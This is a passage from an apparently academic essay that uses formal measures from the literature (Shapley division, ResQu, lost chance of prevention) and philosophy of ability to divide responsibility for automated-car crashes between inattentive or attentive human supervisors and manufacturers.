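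A recording of her reaction time could narrow this down much further. Suppose looking away always makes her 1.6 times slower, the ratio between the two medians. If she braked after 5 seconds, she would have needed about 3.1 while watching, which would have prevented the crash, so the 0.65 becomes 1. If she braked after 7, she would have needed about 4.4 while watching, which would still have been too late, so the 0.65 becomes 0. In practice nobody knows the ratio for a particular person on a particular occasion, but a very late reaction is still some evidence that she would have been late anyway. This counts against treating extreme slowness as proof of guilt.

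The numbers also change if we assess the decision before the trip, when the supervisor does not know whether the car will fail. If it fails on one trip in 1,000, deciding to look away throughout the trip raises the probability of a crash by only about 0.0003. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe blameworthiness as "purely prospective", so strictly their measure gives this smaller figure for the decision. The figure of 0.33 assumes that the car fails. This assumption is harmless when we compare supervisors of the same car, since they all face the same chance of failure, but it matters when we compare cars. Looking away in a car that fails ten times as often is about ten times as risky, even if the resulting crashes look the same.

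### Habits as part of the baseline

All the figures so far compare looking away with watching. Vallentyne (2010), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, instead compares the chance of the outcome after a choice with its chance just before. The earlier chance already reflects how strongly the agent was disposed to choose each option. In his example, a person is 90% disposed to make a loan that will leave her with $2 instead of $1. If she makes it, her choice raises the chance of ending up with $2 from 90% to 100%, so only a tenth of the outcome is attributable to her choice and the rest to luck.

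Suppose the supervisor watches the road nine times out of ten. Before she chooses, the chance that a failure will lead to a crash is 0.9 × 0.17 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.21. Looking away raises it to 0.50, so she is responsible for an increase of 0.29. A supervisor who watches only one time in ten starts at 0.47, and looking away adds just 0.03. In general, her responsibility is the lost chance multiplied by the probability that she would have watched.

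The habitual offender thus bears about a ninth of the responsibility of the person who slipped once. Vallentyne accepts implications of this kind. He thinks that if two people make the same choice, but one has a congenital disorder that makes it harder to put off gratification, that person is less responsible. He also insists that earlier choices count. If someone makes 32 choices in a row, each 90% likely, each choice raises the probability of the final outcome by only about 3 percentage points on average, but together they can account for nearly all of it. A supervisor who has taught herself to ignore the road could therefore be responsible for the crash through her many earlier decisions.

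This answer requires a lot of information, including how often the supervisor looked away and how she acquired the habit, and a supervisor would have an incentive to exaggerate her bad habits. The answer also leaves nobody responsible for a choice that earlier events fully determined, which Vallentyne openly accepts. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's cost term works better for someone who finds it unusually hard to pay attention. It reduces her blame because watching was harder for her, without also reducing blame for everyone who was likely to misbehave.

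### Risks that come to nothing

Two supervisors may both look away for 4 seconds, and one may brake just in time while the other brakes just too late. Hiller and Heitzig (2021), in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, would give both supervisors the same score, because they do not want chance events to affect an agent's responsibility. They illustrate this with someone who could rescue a drowning stranger immediately but hesitates, knowing that with probability p it will soon be too late. Even if she gets a second chance and takes it, she bears responsibility p for the risk.

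The measure adds up these contributions over all of the agent's choices. Suppose a supervisor with 8 seconds available looks up after 3, sees the van and finishes typing a message before she brakes. Looking away adds 0.07. If braking at once would certainly have prevented the crash and finishing the message made it certain, the choice to finish adds 1. The total is 1.07, so the sum is not a probability. Unlike a single comparison between watching and looking away, the sum reflects that a supervisor with more time has more opportunities to correct her mistake and more opportunities to refuse to correct it.

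Hiller and Heitzig propose four measures, which differ in how they handle uncertainty that nobody can express as probabilities. Imagine that the supervisor chooses to look away knowing only that a failure will leave her 2, 4 or 8 seconds. The measures then give:

- 0.07 for the increase in the guaranteed probability of a crash, which is its probability in the best case (8 seconds)
- 0.24 for the increase in the worst-case probability (2 seconds)
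- 0.33 for the largest loss in any of the cases (4 seconds)
- 0.33 for the amount by which that loss exceeds the loss under the least risky option, which here is watching and loses nothing

The largest possible loss is the most sensible of these for a supervisor who cannot know her deadline, because she has to allow for the case in which her attention matters most. It also avoids the odd result that her responsibility varies with a deadline she could not foresee.

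When every option is dangerous, it matters whether we measure that loss directly or as an excess over the least risky option. Suppose the supervisor sees a pale shape that is either the van or a plastic sheet, and braking hard for a plastic sheet could make the car behind hit her. If responsibility is the largest possible loss, she bears some responsibility whatever she does. If it is only the excess, she may bear none even if she guesses wrong, and then perhaps nobody is responsible. Hiller and Heitzig see no reasonable way to avoid both problems. Counting only the excess seems fairer to a supervisor, because she cannot decline to choose.

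The supervisor's score also depends on how the car's failures are treated. Hiller and Heitzig generally do not let agents appeal to probabilities about what other agents will do, because otherwise each soldier in a firing squad could say that someone else would probably have fired. If the car is part of nature and has a known failure rate, the supervisor can point out that failures are rare, and her score for looking away falls to about 0.0003 again. If the car counts as another agent, or if nobody can reliably estimate its failure rate, she has to allow for a failure, and she scores 0.33 on every trip where she looks away, even if nothing goes wrong.

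### Causing the crash as a condition

Many people will find it strange to be responsible for a crash that never happened. Sander Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, who is not the Beckers of the study on blaming drivers, requires that the agent's act actually caused the outcome. If it did not, her degree of responsibility is 0. If it did, and she believed that she could have done better, the degree is

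(rise in the probability of the outcome) + α × (rise in the probability of causing it),

where α sets the weight of the second term, which counts only if it is positive. Both rises are relative to the alternative that makes the outcome least likely and, if several do so equally, to the one least likely to cause it. The probabilities are the agent's own.

In the running case with 4 seconds, looking away raises the probability of a crash by 0.33. It also causes a crash in 33 of 100 failures, whereas watching never does. If looking away caused this crash, her degree is 0.33 × (1 + α). If she would have been late anyway, it is 0. An investigator rarely knows which is true, so both the attributable fraction and the lost chance are needed. The attributable fraction gives the probability that her degree is positive, 0.65, and the lost chance determines how large that degree is.

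In this case the α term only rescales the result, but it matters when the harm would have occurred whatever the agent did. For example, a car might stop only if two remote supervisors both press a button, and each knows for certain that the other will not. Neither can reduce the chance of a crash, so the lost chance is zero for both, and neither is responsible. Sander Beckers finds such results unacceptable. In his example, two assassins shoot the same victim, each believing that the other's bullet would have been enough. On his measure, each has a degree of responsibility of α, because each could have avoided being a cause of the death. The same holds for the two supervisors. Critics may doubt that pressing a useless button would have made either supervisor less responsible, but without the α term, two people who both do nothing are each excused by the other's inaction.

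### No real chance and no attempt

Suppose a supervisor has only 1 second to react. An attentive person stops the car in that time about 3 times in 100. This supervisor is watching a film and never looks up, so her chance of stopping it is zero. The table compares her scores if she knew she would have only 1 second with her scores if she reasonably expected 4 seconds. The scores exclude the effort of watching, take the failure as given and assume that she watches the road nine times out of ten.

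| Measure | Knew she would have 1 s | Reasonably expected 4 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chockler and Halpern | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Vallentyne | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Hiller and Heitzig | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Sander Beckers, if she caused the crash | 0.03 × (1 + α) | 0.83 × (1 + α) |
| Sander Beckers, if she did not | 0 | 0 |

Vallentyne's figure stays at 0.03 because he uses objective chances, and the supervisor in fact had almost no time to react. Hiller and Heitzig allow the model to represent what she reasonably believed, and the figure of 0.83 assumes that it does. Sander Beckers's measure gives zero in about 97 of 100 such crashes, because in those an attentive supervisor would have crashed too.

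If she expected 4 seconds, the low scores look wrong as a measure of blame. She was ready to give up what she thought was a 0.83 chance of preventing the harm, and it was only luck that the actual chance was so low. A driver who shuts her eyes at a junction is just as careless if her brakes happen to be broken. The low scores are right as a measure of causal responsibility, since her inattention probably made no difference to the van's driver.

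The case is harder to judge if she knew that she would have only 1 second. Every measure then puts her responsibility close to zero, although she made no attempt. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a more extreme result. In one example, Jones poisons Smith while another man stands ready to make sure that Smith dies anyway. If that backup was certain to work, Jones's blameworthiness for the death is zero, even though he intended it. They treat intention as a separate part of moral responsibility, so Jones is not innocent, but his degree of blameworthiness is the same as a bystander's.

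The supervisor can make a better case than Jones. She did not want the crash, and nearly all of her attention would have been wasted. If the job was hopeless, that counts against whoever designed it. But a 3 in 100 chance of preventing an injury still matters more than watching a film. She had agreed to watch, and her fault is that she did not. Vallentyne would say that in the strictest sense people are responsible only for their states of mind, and Sander Beckers says that an assassin whose bullet misses is still to blame for shooting. An employer who finds a supervisor spending her shifts watching films can likewise dismiss her before anything has gone wrong.

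## Dividing responsibility between the supervisor and the automated system

If a supervisor had almost no chance of preventing a crash, her lost chance is close to zero, which leaves open who bears the rest of the responsibility. A natural answer is the manufacturer, which built the system and decided how much time it would leave her. The manufacturer, not the supervisor, chose the range of the car's sensors, how early it warns her and how fast it approaches things it may fail to detect. It could also have worked out long before the crash that an attentive supervisor with 2 seconds would react in time only 33 times in 100.

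Moving responsibility to the manufacturer requires both a low prevention probability for the supervisor and a second probability, the chance that the manufacturer would have prevented the crash by acting differently. If a bridge collapses just ahead of the car, the supervisor may have no chance of stopping, but perhaps no manufacturer could have built a car that would have done better.

### Sharing out a collision

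*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) combines such probabilities into a degree of responsibility for each agent. In its example, two autonomous vehicles approach a junction in the snow and will collide unless at least one stops. The first vehicle has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop if it brakes, and the second has a 0.6 chance. Neither brakes, and they collide.

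The calculation begins with the value of a coalition, which can be any group of agents. This is the probability of the harm if the members of the group behave as they actually did and everyone else does whatever makes the harm least likely:

- Both vehicles: neither brakes, so the value is 1.
- The first vehicle alone: only the second brakes, and it fails to stop with probability 0.6.
- The second vehicle alone: only the first brakes, and it fails to stop with probability 0.2.
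- The empty coalition: both brake, and both fail to stop with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

An agent who joins a coalition switches from her best conduct to her actual conduct, and the rise in the value is the difference this makes. For the first vehicle, the rise is 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 if the second vehicle brakes and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it doesn't. Mu and Najib take the average. This is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. (With more agents, it averages over every order in which they could join.) The degrees are:

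- First vehicle: ½ × 0.48 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.64
- Second vehicle: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first vehicle has the higher degree of responsibility because braking would have stopped it 80% of the time, compared with 40% for the second. The two degrees add up to 0.88, which Mu and Najib call the attributable value. It is the probability of the harm given what the agents did, minus the lowest probability they could have achieved together. The remaining 0.12 is due to the snow.

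Mu and Najib prove that the degrees of responsibility always add up to the attributable value, that agents who contribute equally get equal degrees, and that an agent whose conduct makes no difference gets zero. These degrees are best understood as measuring causal responsibility. Mu and Najib do not claim a definitive account of responsibility, and they say they do not aim to formalise moral responsibility because there is no clear consensus about it.

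They also define a yes-or-no test. An agent is responsible if she belongs to a group whose conduct guaranteed the harm, and the others in the group would not have guaranteed it without her. This test fails for a supervisor who looks away with 4 seconds available, because her contribution is a matter of degree. She still brakes in time in half of cases, so nobody's conduct guarantees a crash and nobody is responsible under this test.

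### The missing safeguard

Suppose the woman in the car never brakes, although by watching she would have had a 0.83 chance of preventing the crash in 4 seconds. The manufacturer left out a safeguard, such as a second sensor with its own control of the brakes, that would have prevented the crash with probability 0.99 whatever she did. The coalition values are:

- She never brakes and there is no safeguard: 1
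- She never brakes but there is a safeguard: 0.01
- She watches but there is no safeguard: 0.17
- She watches and there is a safeguard: 0.17 × 0.01 = 0.0017

The degrees follow as before:

- Supervisor: ½ × (0.01 − 0.0017) + ½ × (1 − 0.17) = 0.42
- Manufacturer: ½ × (0.17 − 0.0017) + ½ × (1 − 0.01) = 0.58

With only 2 seconds to react, the probability that an attentive supervisor would be too late rises from 0.17 to 0.67. The same steps then give a degree of responsibility of 0.17 for the supervisor and 0.83 for the manufacturer. Before rounding, the two degrees add up to 0.998 with 4 seconds and 0.993 with 2. The sums are slightly below 1 because some crashes would happen even if the supervisor watched and the car had the safeguard. This would occur in about 2 in 1,000 failures with 4 seconds and 7 in 1,000 with 2.

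The next table adds the supervisor who looks away and the one who watches. The first number in each cell is the supervisor's degree of responsibility and the second is the manufacturer's.

| Supervisor's conduct | 2 s | 4 s | 8 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never brakes | 0.17 / 0.83 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Looks away | 0.12 / 0.79 | 0.16 / 0.33 | 0.04 / 0.05 |
| Watches the road | 0 / 0.67 | 0 / 0.17 | 0 / 0.01 |

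The attentive supervisor's degree of responsibility and her lost chance of prevention are both zero, even when she brakes too late. The other supervisors' degrees of responsibility are just over half their lost chances, because their attention would have made almost no difference if the car had had the safeguard.

The degrees for looking away are low partly because Mu and Najib calculate them from the probability of a crash, not from the fact that one occurred. Someone dividing the cost of an actual crash could instead split it in proportion to the degrees. With 4 seconds, a supervisor who looked away would bear about a third of the cost and the manufacturer two thirds. With 2 seconds, she would bear about a seventh.

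### More time instead of a safeguard

Time itself can be the thing the manufacturer should have provided. Suppose no independent safeguard was possible, but the manufacturer could have installed a sensor with a longer range, which would have given the supervisor 8 seconds instead of 2. The same method gives:

| Supervisor's conduct with 2 s | Supervisor | Manufacturer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watches the road | 0 | 0.66 |
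| Looks away | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Never brakes | 0.66 | 0.33 |

The attentive supervisor has a strong complaint here, because she did what she could and the manufacturer's choice of available time raised the probability of a crash from 0.01 to 0.67. But if she never brakes, she bears most of the responsibility, because more time doesn't help a supervisor who never looks up. When the alternative was the safeguard, the manufacturer's degree of responsibility in the same situation was 0.83.

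How much a low prevention probability counts against the manufacturer therefore depends on what it should have done instead. UNECE expects drivers to supervise less as the system improves. A manufacturer that expects the same cannot rely on earlier warnings alone. For such a manufacturer, leaving out an independent safeguard is the more serious failing.

The degrees of responsibility also depend on the number of companies, which is harder to defend. In the case where the supervisor has 4 seconds available and never brakes, her degree rises from 0.42 to 0.55 if the safeguard required work from two companies and neither did its part. Each company gets 0.22. If instead each company could have supplied a 0.99 safeguard on its own, her degree falls to 0.28. The decrease makes some sense, because there were more ways to prevent the crash without her. The increase is troubling, because a manufacturer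 could reduce the responsibility on its side by giving half the work to a supplier. Counting all the companies behind the car as one agent avoids this problem.

### The cost of doing better

Mu and Najib's degrees do not account for how difficult it would have been for anyone to act differently. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, account for this difficulty by extending Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure to groups. They imagine 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, so he expects his own restraint to achieve nothing. Each fisherman's individual blameworthiness is close to zero, although the group is clearly to blame.

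Friedenberg and Halpern therefore base the group's blame on how much it could have lowered the probability of the harm by coordinating, and reduce that blame according to how hard coordinating would have been. The group bears little blame if the fishermen have no common language, which makes coordinating very hard, and a lot if they could easily have agreed on fines. The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members. It is the only division that distributes all the blame, does not depend on the agents' names, and never lowers an agent's blame when her contribution to every group's blame increases.

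If watching and the safeguard cost nothing, this method gives the same figures in the running case as Mu and Najib's, 0.42 and 0.58. If watching costs a quarter of N, the number that sets how much cost matters, and the safeguard costs a tenth of N, the supervisor's blameworthiness is 0.31 and the manufacturer's is 0.58. If the safeguard instead costs half of N, the supervisor's is 0.37 and the manufacturer's is 0.25. An expensive safeguard thus partly excuses the manufacturer, and even raises the supervisor's figure, because watching was then the less costly way to prevent the crash. How much of this to accept depends on whose costs count. A few euros per car may be a large sum for the manufacturer, but the driver of the van would probably not consider it one.

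The method can also give some blame to a person who did her own part. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a bill fails because five of a committee's seven members vote against it. A member who voted for it has a blameworthiness of 0.022, because she could have pressured the others. Similarly, if an attentive supervisor had noticed on earlier trips that her car reacts late to stationary vehicles, and could easily have reported it, she might bear a little blame for the crash even though she did everything right in the final 4 seconds.

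Some philosophers reject the assumption that all of a group's blame belongs to its members. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Cooper (1968), who compares collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients rather than in fixed amounts from each. A supervisor who relies on the car and a manufacturer who relies on the supervisor may be collectively responsible in this way. Dividing the blame is still useful when someone has to pay, but 0.42 then reflects a fair rule for sharing, not a share of blame that existed before the division.

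### How much the human contributes

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the human's contribution by how much of what finally happens remains unpredictable to someone who knows everything the automation did:

human share = H(Z | automation) / H(Z).

Z is the action that the human and the automation together take. H(Z) is the entropy of Z, which measures how uncertain that action is. It is the sum of −p × log₂ p over the possible actions, where p is the probability of each. H(Z | automation) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, when we know what the automation detected, concluded and selected.

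Suppose an alarm sounds in half of all situations. If the supervisor brakes exactly when it sounds, the alarm predicts her behaviour perfectly and her share is 0. If she ignores the alarm and brakes half of the time for her own reasons, her share is 1. If she does the opposite of what the alarm indicates one time in ten, H(Z) is 1 and the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.47, so her share is 0.47. Her share is the same whether she departs from the alarm wisely or carelessly.

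Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets while an operator makes the final decision. The operator and the system each have a detection sensitivity, which is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average target and the average non-target as each perceives them. The operator combines her own observations with the system's classification optimally. If she and the designers agree about how bad each kind of error is, her share of the responsibility falls below 20% when the system is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. She is almost fully responsible when the system is less than a third as sensitive as she is. An operator can therefore make every final decision and still contribute very little, which is why Douer and Meyer think that demands to keep a human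 in the loop can be misleading.

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied a real case in an Israeli dairy. When a sensor reports that one of the 30 milk containers is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month a faulty sensor reports that a full container is empty, and flushing it ruins the milk. The alert is right 99.975% of the time, whereas the operators estimated that their own judgement was right 90% of the time. After an alert, even if the operator believes the container is full, the chance that it is full is only about 0.2%. Flushing a full container costs 5,040 shekels on average, and going to check an empty one costs 750 shekels in lost production. So the best policy is always to follow the alert, which makes the operator's share of responsibility zero. Yet when managers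 at the dairy were given a scenario in which an operator followed the alert and the milk was lost, they held him fully responsible.

The zero depends on which options the model includes. The shift supervisor, who had filled the container half an hour earlier, objected that the operator could have called him. If the operator suspects that a container is full, the expected loss from flushing it is about 11 shekels (0.00225 × 5,040), so a phone call that settled the question would be worthwhile if it cost less than that. If the operator has no such suspicion, the expected loss is only about 0.14 shekels, and even a short call would hardly be worth it.

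A supervisor's low average share of responsibility is also a poor guide to her share in a rare failure. On most trips the car may detect obstacles far better than she does, but she could see the van and the car missed it. Douer and Meyer acknowledge in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) that their ratio cannot apply to a single past event. The ratio also assumes stable conditions, which fatigue would disrupt.

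For single events, they propose two other measures: how much of the information behind a decision came from the human, and how reasonable her action was given all the information she had. In their example, a warning system reports a signal, but the human's observation strongly suggests there is none. Given both sources, the probability of a signal is only 8%. The human supplied 79% of the information, and rejecting the warning was entirely reasonable, even though there was a signal. These measures would help to judge a supervisor who saw the van and waited because the car had always braked before. They are less useful for one who was still reacting when her time ran out, because she had not yet chosen an action.

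### Adding a deadline to the model

Douer and Meyer admit that their model leaves out time. As a result, it can assign the same share of responsibility to an operator who must approve each strike and to one who can only veto it. These jobs are very different when there is a deadline, because the weapon does not fire if the approval is late but does fire if the veto is late. The woman in the car has the second kind of job, since the car keeps going unless she stops it.

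Douer and Meyer suggest that a version including time would have to measure the speed as well as the amount of information flow, and account for limits on how fast people can process information. Entering the probability of being in time into the present formula is not enough. Suppose the car always fails to detect the van in the same way and leaves an attentive supervisor 2 seconds to react. Knowing everything about the car then doesn't help predict whether she will brake in time on a given occasion. The formula therefore gives her a share of 1, although she is doing her best and will be too late two times out of three.

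A better version would count the available time as part of what the automation did. If failures leave the supervisor 2 seconds or 8 seconds equally often, knowing the available time removes some of the uncertainty, and her share of responsibility falls to 0.54. This is still too high, because all the remaining uncertainty comes from ordinary variation in her reaction time. A useful model would have to separate this variation from what she can control, such as where she looks.

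### Fewer workable options

Another way to describe a manufacturer's influence is by the options it takes away from the supervisor. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, do this for people, robots and vehicles that share a space. An action is feasible if it does not lead to a collision. One agent's causal responsibility for another's movements is the share of the other's feasible actions that it removes, compared with what it would normally be expected to do:

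(feasible actions if it behaves as expected − feasible actions in fact) / feasible actions if it behaves as expected.

In one example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30% of her feasible actions. The robot's responsibility for her movements is 0.3, and her own responsibility for them drops to 0.7. Responsibility can also be negative if an agent gives others more feasible actions than they would expect.

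Although George and colleagues do not discuss handovers, the idea extends to them easily. Imagine a car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary van, with brakes that can slow it by up to 6 m/s². To keep things simple, the supervisor can only brake. Stopping within a distance d requires a deceleration of at least 30² / (2d):

- If the car hands over at 150 metres, she needs at least 3 m/s², so half of the braking range works.
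- At 100 metres she needs at least 4.5 m/s², which leaves a quarter of the range.
- At 75 metres only the hardest braking works, which leaves practically nothing.

If the car should have handed over at 150 metres, a handover at 100 metres removes half of the supervisor's workable options, so she and the manufacturer each have a responsibility of 0.5 for what she does next. A handover at 75 metres removes nearly all of her options, so the manufacturer's responsibility is 1 and hers is 0.

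These numbers assume that the supervisor brakes immediately. An attentive supervisor with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds travels another 75 metres before she brakes, so even after a handover at 150 metres, the hardest braking is her only option. A realistic calculation would subtract the distance she travels while reacting, and average over F(t) because that distance varies.

The comparison must also begin before the handover. George and colleagues ignore how the agents got into their starting positions, so an analysis that began at the handover would take the 75 metres as given and assign the manufacturer no responsibility. The result also depends on when the car should have handed over, which the formula cannot determine.

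An advantage of this approach is that the manufacturer's degree of responsibility does not depend on how the supervisor used her options. Under the Shapley division, a manufacturer that gave her 2 seconds instead of 8 had a lower degree if she never looked up (0.33) than if she watched (0.66). A late handover counts the same in both cases under this approach.

The approach fails when two agents each remove all of someone's options. George and colleagues describe a stationary agent with two others accelerating towards it from opposite sides. The formula assigns neither of them any responsibility, because the other would have hit the stationary agent anyway. The Shapley value avoids this by also including the case where the other agent holds back.

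### The burden of being capable

Under Mu and Najib's method, the vehicle with the better chance of stopping bears more responsibility for the collision, and the same is true of supervisors. Suppose two supervisors have 4 seconds to react, and neither ever looks up from her phone. When they watch the road, one has a median reaction time of 2 seconds and the other of 4. In the case with the missing safeguard, the faster supervisor's degree of responsibility is 0.46 and the slower one's is 0.25. It seems unfair that the faster one bears almost twice as much responsibility for the same behavior because of her reflexes. The rule may also discourage people from improving, because a supervisor who refuses training lowers her share of responsibility for any crash she later fails to prevent.

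One reply is that ability brings duties. If a strong swimmer and a poor swimmer both watch a child drown, we expect more of the strong swimmer because she could have done more. The method also doesn't penalise ability itself. A supervisor who watches the road has a degree of responsibility of zero however fast she can react, and her speed counts against her only if she doesn't use it. Mu and Najib likewise find it reasonable that a vehicle that is certain to stop if it brakes should bear more responsibility than one that might not stop, if both are equally likely not to brake.

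This reply is convincing for abilities that a supervisor knows about and has agreed to use. A professional who has trained for emergencies and accepted the job has less excuse for ignoring the road than a customer who has just bought the car. The reply is weaker for fast reflexes that a supervisor doesn't know she has, since they cannot have affected what she thought she owed to others. It would be fairer to base both supervisors' blame on the probability of preventing the crash that a person in their position could reasonably have expected. Their causal responsibility can still differ, because the faster supervisor's attention was more likely to prevent the crash.

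Friedenberg and Halpern support a related distinction between ability and effort. Two members of their committee hold the same beliefs and vote the same way, but one could have changed her vote at a cost of 500 and the other at a cost of 2,000. The first member's blameworthiness is 0.120 and the second's is 0.073. Blaming someone more because the right action was easy for her is less controversial than blaming her more because the action was likely to succeed.

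Manufacturers have less reason to complain that the method penalises ability, because they largely decide how capable they and their supervisors are. If the best available safeguard had worked only half the time, the manufacturer's degree of responsibility in the 4-second case would fall from 0.58 to 0.29, and that of a supervisor who never brakes would rise from 0.42 to 0.62. This is reasonable if nobody knew how to build a better safeguard. If the manufacturer never tried to build one, the calculation should use the safeguard that a reasonable effort would have produced, just as it should treat a supervisor who ignored the manual as knowing what it says.

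## Whether an attentive supervisor who reacts too late could have done otherwise

Out of 100 attentive supervisors with 4 seconds to brake, 17 brake too late. Their lost chance of prevention is zero, but all 17 are responsible under the role rule, and the slowest 15 are at fault under a personal test set at the 85th percentile. None of these verdicts depends on whether the 17 were able to brake in time.

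Many philosophers think that responsibility depends on this. According to the Principle of Alternative Possibilities, a person is morally responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. Under this principle, all 17 are excused if they could not have braked in time. If they could have, they may still have other excuses.

### The missed putt

Saying that a supervisor "could" have reacted in time may refer to a general ability or to a specific ability, the ability to do it on this occasion. Storrs-Fox (2025), in *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP*, imagines the tennis player Rafael Nadal ill in bed. Nadal still has the general ability to serve faster than 110 miles per hour, but he lacks the specific ability. The principle concerns specific abilities, and the 83 attentive supervisors who reacted in time show only that attentive supervisors have the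 general one.

The philosopher J. L. Austin thought that people sometimes fail to do what they are specifically able to do. He imagined missing a very short putt and insisted that he could have holed it in "conditions as they precisely were". His ability was fallible, meaning it sometimes failed when he exercised it. If Austin is right, a supervisor who braked after 4.5 seconds may have been able to brake within 4 but failed to.

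Others, including Bernard Berofsky, reply that Austin had only the general ability to hole putts like this one. If specific abilities never fail, the 83 supervisors who braked in time had the ability and the other 17 lacked it. But this makes every failed attempt proof of inability. A surgeon who botches an easy operation would have been unable to perform it that day. Berofsky's side can say that she was able to prepare better, but this moves the question to an earlier time, and it doesn't apply if her preparation was faultless.

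Storrs-Fox assumes that Austin is right and does not try to settle the dispute. The assumption is plausible for supervisors, because we ordinarily distinguish a driver who was too slow this time from one whose foot was trapped under the pedal.

### Ability as a proportion of successes

If abilities can fail, some will fail more often than others. *Agents' Abilities* (Jaster 2020) defends a "success view", on which having the ability to perform an action means succeeding in a sufficient proportion of the realistic situations in which the agent intends to perform it. If the attentive supervisor always intends to brake, and these situations match the running case, the proportion is her prevention probability, which is 0.83 when she has 4 seconds.

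Jaster rejects two older views, partly because they handle degrees of ability badly. On the first, a person is able to do something if she does it in at least one possible situation that fits her nature and circumstances. A supervisor with 1 second to react would then be able to prevent the crash, because about 3 in 100 attentive supervisors react that fast. On the second, she is able to prevent it provided she would succeed if she tried. The answer is then either yes or no, so it is hard to say that a supervisor with 8 seconds is better able to prevent the crash than one with 4.

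### Failing even to try

In *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, Storrs-Fox (2023) objects that Jaster leaves out one kind of failure. In his example, Emma can take a red sugar ball only by trying to take it. She succeeds whenever she tries, but there is a small risk that a mental slip, such as a moment of distraction, will prevent her from trying, so her ability is slightly fallible. But if we count only the situations in which she intends or tries to take the ball, she succeeds in all of them, and her ability looks perfect.

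A supervisor can fail in the same way, by never noticing that an alarm is sounding or that the car is not slowing down. Suppose this happens to 10 of the 17 attentive supervisors who are too late. Then only 90 of the 100 try to brake, and 83 of those (92%) succeed. If it happened to all 17, everyone who tried would succeed, and the supervisors' ability would look perfect even though 17 of the 100 crashed.

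Jaster could reply that a supervisor, unlike Emma, intends the whole time to brake if the car does not. All 100 situations then count, and the proportion returns to 83%. This reply works only while the supervisor keeps that intention in mind, and one way to be inattentive is to lose it for a few seconds.

Jaster also suggests, tentatively, that we can measure the ability to form an intention by how often someone forms it when she has an overriding reason to. Storrs-Fox answers that a person may fail to form the intention to eat his spinach because he dislikes spinach, which doesn't make him unable to form it. He may also fail to form it under the pressure of an overriding reason, although he would form it easily in his calmer actual situation. Neither objection is strong in the case of the van. A supervisor who sees it has no comparable reason to leave the brake alone, and her actual situation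 is already an emergency. If she tends to freeze in emergencies, she is less able to brake in them.

Storrs-Fox's own account begins with the successes and asks how easily each could have been a failure:

1. Take a situation in which the supervisor brakes in time.
2. Collect the situations that could easily have occurred instead, along with that one.
3. Remove those in which she intentionally does not brake.
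4. The share of the remaining situations in which she fails to brake in time is the "fragility" of her success.

In a hypothetical set of 110 such situations, the supervisor brakes in time in 83, brakes too late in 7, never notices the problem in 10, and deliberately leaves the brake alone in 10. Excluding the deliberate cases, she fails in 17 of 100, so her success has a fragility of 0.17. Storrs-Fox's method thus counts it as a failure of ability when she never notices the problem, but not when she notices it and decides to do nothing.

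The fallibility of an ability is the lowest fragility among all the person's realistic successes. Storrs-Fox chooses the lowest because learning a difficult trick shot does not make a golfer worse at holing putts, as long as he can still use his ordinary stroke. A supervisor who looks away has only a 0.50 chance of braking in time, but while she is still free to look up, watching the road is a realistic way for her to succeed. Her ability is then as good as the attentive supervisor's, but she is not using it. The lost chance of prevention involves the same comparison.

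### The chance of having been able

Jaster and Storrs-Fox would treat 0.83 as a degree of ability that every attentive supervisor has. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, offers a different interpretation, in which 0.83 is the chance that an attentive supervisor is able to brake in time at all.

Mandelkern begins with Susie, a five-year-old who throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye about once in 1,000 throws. Many philosophers deny that she is able to hit it on her next throw, even if she then does, because she does not control whether she hits it. Mandelkern asks how likely it is that she will be able to hit it. The natural answer is 0.1%, but it would have to be zero if ability required control. He concludes that ability does not require control, and that anyone who tries to do something and succeeds was able to do it.

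Mandelkern's basketball example is meant to show that when people judge the chance that Susie can hit the bullseye, they are not just giving the chance that she will. Ginger makes 10% of her free throws, and there is a 20% chance that her coach will send her on to shoot one. The chance that she will score is therefore 2%, but the chance that she can score still seems to be 10%. These judgments are Mandelkern's own, supported by what he calls informal polling, so the evidence is suggestive rather than strong.

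In the basic examples, the chance that someone is able to do something equals the chance that she succeeds if she tries. For an attentive supervisor with 2 seconds to react, that chance is 0.33. If a car's failures often leave 2 seconds, a manufacturer's statement to customers that "you can step in when the system fails" will usually be false on those occasions.

On the simplest version of the analysis that Mandelkern favours, "she is able to brake in time" means "if she tries to brake in time, she will succeed". After a crash, a supervisor who tried to brake but was too late therefore counts as having been unable to brake in time, and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities excuses her. But a supervisor who never noticed the problem might have succeeded if she had tried, so she may count as having been able to, and so lose the excuse. It would be odd to treat them differently when both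 were watching the road. Mandelkern accepts that the simplest version has well-known counterexamples and thinks a more complex one is needed.

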